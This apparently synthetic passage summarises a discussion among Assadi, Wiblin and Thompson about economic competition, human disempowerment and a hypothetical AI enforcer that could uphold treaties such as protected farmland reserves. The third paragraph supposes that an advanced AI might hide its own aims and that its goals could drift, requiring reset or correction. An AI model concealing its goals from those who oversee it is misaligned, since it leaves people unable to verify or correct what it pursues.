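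Competition does not seem so strict today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though Assadi thinks they could become more competitive if they didn't. He replies that the present may be unusual, because people are far richer than they need to be to survive and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every wasteful practice. If growth and invention slowed, competition would have more time to eliminate such practices, and keeping valuable land for a few farmers would be one of them.

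AI might make promises last longer than they ever have. Human governments go back on promises partly because the people who made them die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that their operators might be able to copy them, or reset them if their goals drifted. The AI enforcer that Wiblin suggested could therefore keep protecting the weaker side even after the other side became far more powerful.

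Nobody could build such an enforcer today. The parties would need to know its aims, but designers can't yet reliably tell when and why even simple AI systems will pursue particular aims, as Thompson notes, and an advanced system might hide its own. The enforcer would also have to stay stronger than any alliance that wanted to break the deal. If the other machines kept improving, it would have to improve too, without changing its goals. It would have to settle questions that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen, such as whether warming the reserve by 2 °C amounts to taking it. People would want to correct its mistakes, but any power to correct it could also let a stronger party corrupt it.

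People may lose their influence before anyone can build a trustworthy enforcer. They could therefore start with weaker protections, such as a constitutional right to keep farmland, and ask an enforcer to take them over later. A community that withdrew early could still benefit from such a right, but unless its members kept voting, it would depend on people who remained in the wider society to win it.
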